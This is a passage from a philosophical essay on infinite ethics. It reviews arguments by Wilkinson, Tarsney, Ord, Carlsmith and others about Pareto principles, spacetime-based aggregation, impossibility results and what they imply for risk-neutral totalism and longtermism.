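|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dance A | p₁: 1 | p₂: 0 | p₃: 1 | p₄: 0 | p₅: 1 | … |
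| Dance B | p₁: 1 | p₂: 0 | p₄: 0 | p₆: 0 | p₃: 1 | … |

Pareto for persons implies that the dances are equally good, since everyone fares the same in both. Pareto for positions implies that dance A is better, since every position has at least as much value in A, and some, such as x₃, have more. A theory can satisfy only one of these principles.

The philosopher Amanda Askell keeps Pareto for persons, on the ground that ethics is about people and not about how welfare is distributed over spacetime. A case that Jonsson (2021), in *Infinite Utility*, adapts from Cain supports this view. One person is born in each period and lives for two. Their first period is bad and their second is twice as good as the first was bad, but the next person's first period is worse still:

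| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Whole life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | −2 | 4 | | | 2 |
| p₂ | | −8 | 16 | | 8 |
| p₃ | | | −32 | 64 | 32 |
| p₄ | | | | −128 | 128 |
| Total | −2 | −4 | −16 | −64 | |

In this world, every life is good overall, but the total value in each period is negative. If times are the locations, this world is worse than one where every life is worth exactly zero. Wilkinson's framework allows an expansionist to avoid this by assigning the value of a whole life to a single point, such as the person's birth, but this does not resolve the case of the dancers.

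Wilkinson's main argument for spacetime is that the alternative leaves too much incomparable. If you had to let either every second person or every fifth person in an infinite line be killed, nearly everyone would say that letting every fifth be killed is less bad. Wilkinson adapts an argument of Askell's to show that Pareto for persons rules out this judgment. The argument assumes that the ranking does not depend on which people stand where, as long as they stand in the same places under both options.

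Let the same people line up in a new order. Since each relevant group is infinite, we can choose an order that meets two conditions:

- Killing every second person in the new line kills only people who would have died as every fifth person in the old line, and spares at least one of those.
- Killing every fifth person in the new line kills everyone who would have died as every second person in the old line, and at least one more.

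Now suppose that killing every fifth is at least as good as killing every second. Writing ≽ for "at least as good as" and ≻ for "better than", we get

fifth (old) ≽ second (old) ≻ fifth (new) ≽ second (new) ≻ fifth (old),

so an outcome is better than itself. A similar reordering rules out the opposite ranking, and the options are therefore incomparable. Askell accepts this conclusion. Wilkinson considers it a good reason to give up Pareto for persons.

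Jonsson describes a version that matters directly to longtermists. A society can conserve a resource, so that everyone has a life of value 2 forever, or deplete it, so that the first two generations have value 3 and all later ones have value 1. The choice changes who is born, so if persons are the locations, each option includes infinitely many people who exist only if it is chosen. The existing principles for persons then cannot rank conservation above depletion, which makes such an axiology of little use for thinking about the long term.

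### The argument from chaos

In *Chaos, add infinitum*, Wilkinson argues that ordinary choices have the same structure, because small acts have large and unpredictable effects. Delaying someone on the way home can change which child they conceive. In a talk on the same problem, Wilkinson calculates that moving one person to the other side of the world changes the gravitational force on the Earth as if the planet's mass had changed by up to six milligrams. After 170 million years, the Earth is typically about a metre from where it would otherwise have been, and the gap keeps growing.

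In an infinite universe, any two acts would then lead to outcomes that differ almost at random at infinitely many locations. If all that matters is how many people have each level of welfare, every outcome is equally good, since each has infinitely many people at every level. If we add Pareto for persons but still ignore position, the outcomes are incomparable, by the argument about the firing line. So Wilkinson concludes that position must matter.

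Position alone is not enough, because the difference between two such outcomes behaves like a random walk. However many lives you save at the start, the running total keeps returning to zero, so neither outcome stays ahead for good. Wilkinson again uses the area under the graph, which is supposed to diverge with certainty to either +∞ or −∞.

That last step appears to be mistaken. After n steps, the area is typically about n^1.5 in size, while the steps before any fixed time contribute only about n. An early lead therefore becomes negligible and can't permanently fix the area's sign. With probability 1, the area swings between ever larger positive and negative values, so the stronger principle yields no ranking either.

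This failure does less harm to practical decisions than it might seem. Wilkinson worries that incomparable outcomes leave expected values undefined, but SVPD compares prospects without first ranking outcomes. Chaotic effects also cancel if they are equally probable under both options. The argument from the firing line is stronger because it also covers effects we can foresee.

Jonsson suggests a third kind of location, the "person at a time", meaning whoever is born at a given time. Conservation is then better than depletion, since the person born in each period after the second is better off under conservation, whoever that person is. The world of bad beginnings and better endings is also good on this view, because only whole lives count. Jonsson develops the view only for a simple model with one birth per period, at the same times in every possible future. The view can still conflict with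 Pareto for persons if the same people could be born in a different order.

### The planet Erid

Spatiotemporal expansionism needs a distance between any two points in space and time, but in physics there is no such distance that all observers agree on. Wilkinson shows the difficulty with an imaginary planet, Erid, whose civilisation will last forever. Eridians are born at regular intervals and have equally happy lives. If you visit, your spacecraft will slightly disturb Erid's star and set the whole system drifting, but no Eridian will be better or worse off.

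On a diagram that shows the undisturbed system at rest, its births lie straight up the time axis. Births in the drifting system lie along a slanted line, slightly further from the starting point, so the growing circle reaches the undisturbed births first. The undisturbed system's lead grows without limit, however slow the drift, so the visit makes the world worse. But the drifting Eridians can equally regard themselves as at rest, and on their diagram the visit makes the world better.

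If the ranking depended on the judge's velocity, an agent could turn the worse outcome into the better one by speeding up. Requiring the rankings at all velocities to agree would leave even this ordinary case unranked.

Frank Arntzenius considered a different measure, the spacetime interval, on which all observers agree. If time and distance are in matching units, it is

s² = Δx² + Δy² + Δz² − Δt².

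The points within a fixed interval of p form a region that stretches to infinity along the paths of light rays, so it can contain infinite value. To fix this problem, Wilkinson uses the fact that an agent's choice can make a difference only within their future light cone, the set of points that a signal from them could reach. If p lies in the agent's past, each region overlaps that cone in only a finite volume.

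To see why, suppose p is at the agent's position but a time T before the choice. A point at distance x and time t after the choice has a squared interval from p of size (t + T)² − x², or (t² − x²) + 2tT + T². Inside the light cone, t² − x² is never negative, so a point there can lie within the region of size r only if 2tT + T² ≤ r. This puts an upper limit on t, and therefore on x.

The new rule ranks one world above another if some starting point gives a finite total that stays positive and none gives one that stays negative. In both worlds, the nth Eridian birth is the same distance from the moment of the visit, because the Eridians' own clocks show the same time. The differences cancel, and Wilkinson concludes that the worlds are equally good.

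Other starting points complicate this conclusion. If the starting point is on the undisturbed star's path, a time T before the visit, the squared interval to the nth birth is n² + 2nT + T² in the undisturbed system and n² + 2γnT + T² in the drifting one, where the time-dilation factor γ is slightly more than 1. If T is large enough, the undisturbed births stay ahead permanently. A starting point on the drifting system's path, extended backwards, gives the opposite result. Taken literally, the rule therefore makes the two worlds incomparable. This is better than a verdict that changes with the observer's speed, but Wilkinson wanted the two worlds to be equal.

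Wilkinson expects the method to work in most realistic curved spacetimes, with the appropriate metric in place of s, but does not prove it. Two of the method's assumptions matter for longtermism. The first is that options differ only within the agent's future light cone, which an evidential decision theorist would deny because of our near-copies elsewhere. The second is that a finite region can hold only finite value, which a supertask that simulated infinitely many minds would violate. It is also unclear how far people in a baby universe are from us. So expansionism is least secure in the scenarios that make infinite predictable effects a serious possibility.

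### Ord's hyperreal method

Ord's hyperreal sums also depend on the order of addition. The established rule for comparing streams of value over time is the overtaking criterion, which ranks one stream above another if its running total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. Ord represents an infinite sum by its whole sequence of running totals, so ω, the value of 1 + 1 + 1 + …, is the sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on.

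Two sequences count as the same number if they agree at a "large" set of positions. An *ultrafilter* determines which sets are large, so that for every set of positions, either that set or its complement is large, subject to some consistency rules. Sometimes the choice of ultrafilter affects the answer. For example, the running totals for P₈ minus P₇ are 1, 0, 1, 0, …, so the sum is 1 if the set of odd positions is large and 0 if the set of even positions is.

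Ord prefers to accept only those claims that hold on every ultrafilter. This ranks streams exactly as the overtaking criterion does, so it settles no more of the hard cases. But the overtaking criterion gives only an order, while Ord's method also measures how good each option is. On the same evenly spaced line, P₁₂ is better than P₁₁ by about 0.005ω, which you could compare with other infinite amounts or multiply by a probability.

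Choosing a particular ultrafilter would let us rank every pair of streams, but nobody can fully specify one. Tarsney and Wilkinson find it very hard to imagine what could give one ultrafilter, out of uncountably many, a special role in ethics.

The method also needs a starting point. If the stream 1, 2, 3, … begins one period later, with a 0 in front, its value falls by ω. The Big Bang might provide a natural starting point in time, but space has no known centre. Expansionism avoids this choice by using many starting points, but it gives no verdict when they disagree. Ord's method needs a single privileged origin, and he accepts that the theory would need substantial further development to work in a physically realistic universe.

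## The case for giving up risk-neutral totalism

A better method of adding up value might settle more of the hard cases, but no method can remove every difficulty, because some principles that are compatible in finite worlds contradict each other in infinite ones. Tarsney and Wilkinson describe four such impossibility results. One is the conflict between Pareto for persons and Pareto for points in spacetime. The other three concern impartiality, risk and completeness, and any of them might lead someone to give up risk-neutral totalism.

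### Pareto against anonymity

According to Weak Pareto, a world is better if every location in it has more value. According to Unrestricted Anonymity, two worlds with the same locations are equally good if they have the same number of locations at each level of value. Luc Van Liedekerke first showed in 1995 that these principles conflict. Suppose, for example, that there is one location for every integer, and location n has value n. Raising every value by 1 makes the world better according to Weak Pareto, but the two worlds are equally good according to Unrestricted Anonymity, because each still has exactly one location at every integer value.

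| Location | … | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | … | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
| After | … | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | … |

Weak Pareto implies that the second world is better. But each world has exactly one location at every integer value, so Unrestricted Anonymity implies that they are equally good. The two principles would still conflict if you raised every value by a million.

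The example needs a set of values with no highest or lowest member. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) show in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* that a rule can satisfy both principles as long as the possible values contain no set ordered like the integers. A continuous scale from 0 to 1 contains such a set (…, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, …), so limiting how good or bad a life can be is not enough. But their rule works if value starts at a lowest level and rises in fixed steps. It prefers the world with fewer generations at the lowest level and breaks ties by looking at the next level up.

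This does not help a totalist. The rule would give up enormous gains for infinitely many generations to raise a single one from the lowest level. If infinitely many generations are at the lowest level in both worlds, the worlds rank equally, even if every second generation is a thousand times better off in one of them. Full Pareto, which SoD implies, also conflicts with Unrestricted Anonymity even when there are only two levels of value. Give value 1 to every fourth location in one world and to every second location in another, with 0 everywhere else. The second world is better at infinitely many locations and worse at none, so it is better according to Pareto. But both worlds have infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so they are equally good according to Unrestricted Anonymity.

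So totalists have to drop Unrestricted Anonymity, and nearly all of them do. Ord drops it too, since an infinite rearrangement of values can change a hyperreal sum, although swapping finitely many never does. Whether this sacrifices impartiality is disputed, because impartiality may require only Finite Anonymity, which covers swaps among finitely many locations.

Carlsmith, in *On infinite ethics*, explains why the loss still matters. His example adds a third world with the same integer pattern but an entirely different set of people. This world looks exactly as good as both the original and the improved one, but it can't be equal to both if the improved world is better. Defenders of Pareto usually reply that the third world is incomparable with each of the others. In that case, you might pay a dollar to move from the original world to the improved one, then trade the improved world for the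 third, and the third for the original. You would be back where you started with a dollar less, without ever having accepted a worse world in a trade.

### Better for everyone, worse for certain

Wilkinson illustrates the conflict over risk with a case called Egregious Energy. Humanity will last forever, and a society can adopt a new fuel that benefits people for a while but leaves pollution that fades without ever disappearing. To use simpler numbers than Wilkinson's, suppose the benefits last for N periods, where N is at least k with probability 1/k. Adopting the fuel raises value by 1 in each of the first N periods and lowers it by 1/(2k) in each later period k.

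| N | Probability | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | … | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | −1/4 | −1/6 | −1/8 | … | −∞ |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1 | 1 | −1/6 | −1/8 | … | −∞ |
| 3 | 1/12 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1/8 | … | −∞ |
| … | … | … | … | … | … | … | −∞ |
| Expected change | | 1 | 3/8 | 2/9 | 5/32 | … | +∞ |

The expected change in period k is

1/k − (1 − 1/k) × 1/(2k) = (k + 1)/(2k²),

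which is positive for every k, so the fuel improves everyone's prospects. But whatever N turns out to be, the gains add up to N and the losses add up to infinity. By SoD, every possible outcome is infinitely worse than leaving the fuel in the ground.

If humanity had a last period, the pollution would do only finite harm, and a long enough run of benefits would outweigh it, but in an endless future no run is long enough. We therefore cannot hold both that a prospect is better if it raises expected value at every location and that it is better if it is certain to turn out better, although a totalist can hold both in the finite case. SVPD does not settle this case.

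The location-by-location method of Arntzenius, Bostrom and Meacham favours the fuel. This view is attractive because anyone thinking only of their own prospects, before N was known, would also want the fuel. Wilkinson, who compares whole outcomes first, would refuse it because every outcome of adopting it scores −∞ relative to a world without the fuel.

Wilkinson gives two arguments. First, a decision theory should help us get what we ultimately care about, and an impartial agent who cares about how the world goes should not choose an option that is certain to make it worse. Second, the ranking of prospects should depend on the ranking of outcomes. If we move the one unit of gain in the outcome where N is 1 to later periods, it cancels the losses of periods 2 to 10 and most of the loss in period 11. By SoD, the new outcome is exactly as good as the old one. If we do the same for every N,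 no period gains anything, and the location-by-location method now advises against the fuel, although we have only replaced outcomes with equally good ones.

A defender of the rival view can answer that the replacement changed each person's prospects, which are important. That position is coherent but odd for a totalist, who cares about how much value there is and not about who receives it. Wilkinson's side therefore seems more natural for a totalist. But a totalist who takes it can no longer use John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, a classic argument for risk-neutral utilitarianism, to support the theory in an infinite world, because the theorem uses stronger versions of both principles.

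### Complete rankings that nobody can describe

Unlike the unrestricted version, Finite Anonymity is compatible with Pareto. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that some ranking satisfies both and compares every pair of worlds. Svensson first ranked one world above another if, after a reshuffle of finitely many locations, it has at least as much value everywhere and more somewhere. This leaves most pairs unranked. To fill the gaps, Svensson used a lemma that guarantees a complete ranking exists without identifying one.

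The lemma depends on the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many arbitrary selections with no rule for making them. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, proved that this dependence is unavoidable, even with only Weak Pareto. Any such ranking yields a non-measurable set, one too irregular to have a size. Some models of set theory contain no such sets, and almost all of economics and classical analysis still works in them. Zame also proved that nobody can explicitly describe such a ranking. Luc Lauwers reached a similar result by a different method. *Social welfare relations and irregular sets* (2020) adds that these rankings need strictly more of the axiom of choice than the irregular sets Zame and Lauwers derived from them.

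Zame also claimed that almost every pair of worlds must be a tie. Greinecker and Nielsen (2025), in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, refute it with a small change to Svensson's construction that leaves almost no ties. The mistake does not affect Zame's other theorems.

Dubey and Laguzzi's condition also applies here, so an explicit and complete ranking is possible if value comes in suitable steps. But *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020) shows that under a somewhat stronger Pareto principle, a complete ranking again requires an irregular set, even if each generation has only two possible levels of value.

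Tarsney and Wilkinson think that a ranking nobody can describe would be arbitrary in the same way as a choice of ultrafilter, since it would contain infinitely many brute facts about what is better than what. They regard this as a fairly strong argument for accepting incompleteness. The theorem guarantees gaps in the ranking, but these may not affect the choices we actually face, and they would be a serious objection to totalism only if they were widespread among those choices.

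### Is infinity everyone's problem?

Totalists can reply that their rivals are no better off. The conflict between Pareto and anonymity does not depend on addition, so it affects any view that accepts both principles. Prioritarians also add up value, so they get infinite totals too. For averagists, saving a life does not change the average welfare of an infinite population, if it has one. Replacing anonymity with a concern for equality does not help egalitarians, because Pivato and Fleurbaey (2024) report in *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics* that Pareto is also in tension with aversion to inequality.

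Carlsmith extends the reply to people who do not rank outcomes by any formula. He compares a world where infinitely many people live in an endless heaven, and each once gets a speck of dust in the eye, with a world where infinitely many people live in an endless hell, and each once gets a lollipop. He argues that even a virtue ethicist needs to be able to choose between these worlds.

This is a good answer to anyone who wants to replace totalism with averageism or egalitarianism because of the problems infinite worlds raise. But it does not show that all views suffer equally. Someone who decides mainly by promises, rights and the needs of people nearby can leave many infinite worlds unranked and still know what to do most of the time. Gaps in the ranking are a bigger problem for a longtermist totalist, because they may appear in choices about human survival.

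### Four ways out

Tarsney and Wilkinson consider four more drastic alternatives, all of which appear to weaken the case for longtermism.

*Pure time discounting* gives value less weight the later it occurs, simply because of its date. If the weight falls by 1 per cent a year and every year has the same value, an endless future is worth 100 times as much as its first year. The great advantage of this view is that it gives each future a finite number, which we can compare and multiply by probabilities. Tjalling Koopmans and others have defended discounting as necessary for evaluating infinite futures at all.

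At the same rate, one life today counts for as much as about 23,000 lives a thousand years from now. Frank Ramsey blamed this kind of preference on a weak imagination, and it violates even Finite Anonymity. Discounting also keeps the total finite only if value does not grow too fast. If value grows by 2 per cent a year for ever, the discounted total is infinite again. Discounting over time also does not help if space is infinite, since infinitely many people could exist today. We would need to discount by distance as well, and it is hard to say from where, unless each agent treats their own location as the moral centre of the universe.

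According to *agent-relative and strongly non-consequentialist views*, outcomes have no impartial value, or their impartial value has little to do with what we should do. The best argument for these views is that most of our firmest moral reasons do not seem to depend on the state of the universe as a whole. A parent who pulls a child out of a river is not trying to increase total value and does not need to know whether space is infinite. If such a view is right, longtermism loses its main argument, although we might still have duties not to harm future people.

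Ordinary deontology does not avoid the problem, though. If you accept rights and promises but also think there is some reason to make the world better, you still need to know when one infinite world is better than another. Partiality does not avoid it either, because any fixed weight for strangers, however small, gives an infinite sum when there are infinitely many of them. You would have to let the weight shrink towards zero or give up the reason to make the world better altogether. You would then struggle to explain why someone with no personal stake should choose the heaven with dust over the hell with lollipops.

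*Narrow person-affecting views* count only those who will exist whatever the agent chooses. This fits the common thought that we should help people but have no duty to create them. It also excludes the possible inhabitants of baby universes, none of whom is sure to exist, and most people in the far future, because even small acts can change who is born. But in Jonsson's choice between conserving a resource for ever and depleting it for the benefit of the first two generations, these views favour depletion, since nobody who would suffer from it exists in both futures. They are also indifferent to creating someone whose life would be nothing but pain.

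Despite these costs, the view does not solve the problem of infinite value. The people in distant regions of an infinite universe exist whatever we do, so their total welfare is still infinite or undefined. Wilkinson observes that narrow person-affecting views, egalitarian views and average views all typically fail to avoid this problem.

*Ignoring small probabilities* targets the problems more precisely than the other three options. You calculate expected value as before, but assume that sufficiently improbable events will not happen. Bradley Monton defends a policy of this kind. It keeps additivity and impartiality, and might let us disregard baby universes and supertasks and so avoid the incomparability and fanaticism they cause. But it could also eliminate much of longtermism, since a one-in-a-million chance of a trillion good lives is worth nothing if the threshold is higher than one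 in a million.

Wherever we set the threshold, the policy works badly when many people follow it. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and a million people each do something with an independent one-in-two-million chance of causing a catastrophe. Each ignores the risk, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 39 per cent. The policy's verdicts also depend on how we divide up the possibilities, since we can split any likely event into versions that are each improbable enough to ignore. And an infinite universe is not improbable, so we would still need SoD or something like it to handle the infinite background.

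### What the authors prefer

Tarsney and Wilkinson judge that each of these alternatives has worse drawbacks than the proposed extensions of totalism. They expect some readers to disagree, and grant that infinity counts somewhat in favour of views less favourable to longtermism. Their judgement seems right to me, partly because the alternatives do so little to solve the problems of infinite value. Neither discounting over time nor narrow person-affecting views solve the problems raised by infinite space, so their supporters would need the totalist's extensions anyway.

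Tarsney and Wilkinson both lean towards totalism, but only Wilkinson also leans towards risk neutrality, though Tarsney thinks that the correct principles for risk will have similar implications in practice. If every plausible extension turned out to make most real choices incomparable, both would see that as a good reason to reject risk-neutral totalism. They hope this will not happen, and say that nobody has yet shown this.

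### Leaving the question to the future

Another response is to wait. In *On infinite ethics*, Carlsmith argues that a satisfactory theory is more than a few papers away and may require mathematics, physics and concepts that we do not have. He would be nervous about anyone who gave up work on biological risks to pursue an infinite payoff. He advises helping humanity reach a wiser and more capable future and letting our successors take over from there. He does not expect them to dismiss the subject, and can imagine them being horrified at how casually we treated it.

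OscarD (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are longtermist ideas getting harder to find?*, a review of the whole Oxford volume. OscarD was looking for new ideas that could change what a longtermist organisation does, and called Tarsney and Wilkinson's chapter good but "quite incremental". The review suggested that infinite ethics could mostly wait, perhaps for AI systems that are better at philosophy than we are, and that the ethics of creating and deleting digital minds seemed more urgent. OscarD questioned the chapter's usefulness without objecting to its argument. But the review underrates how practical the chapter's main worry is. If an infinite axiology might be unable to rank efforts to prevent extinction, an organisation that funds such efforts has a reason to care.

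Postponing the question also seems to assume part of the answer. The plan is to keep humanity going so that wiser people can decide what to do about infinite value. That is a good plan if their existence improves the world's prospects, but SVPD does not determine whether it does when they might create a mixed population like the one in P₇ and P₈. Other theories imply that the plan is not worthwhile. With a steep enough discount rate, it hardly matters what our successors work out in a thousand years, and on a narrow person-affecting view most of them do not count.

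We can defend Carlsmith's advice on more modest grounds. A catastrophe this century would kill billions of people who are already alive, and almost every moral view gives us reason to prevent that. We can also reasonably expect people who understand infinite value to handle it better than people who do not, even if we cannot yet say what "better" means. These reasons support avoiding catastrophe, but they do not determine how much we should sacrifice for the far future beyond what the present generation's interests already justify. A foundation that funds both malaria nets and extinction prevention has to decide this year how to divide its budget, and that decision will give the far future some particular weight.
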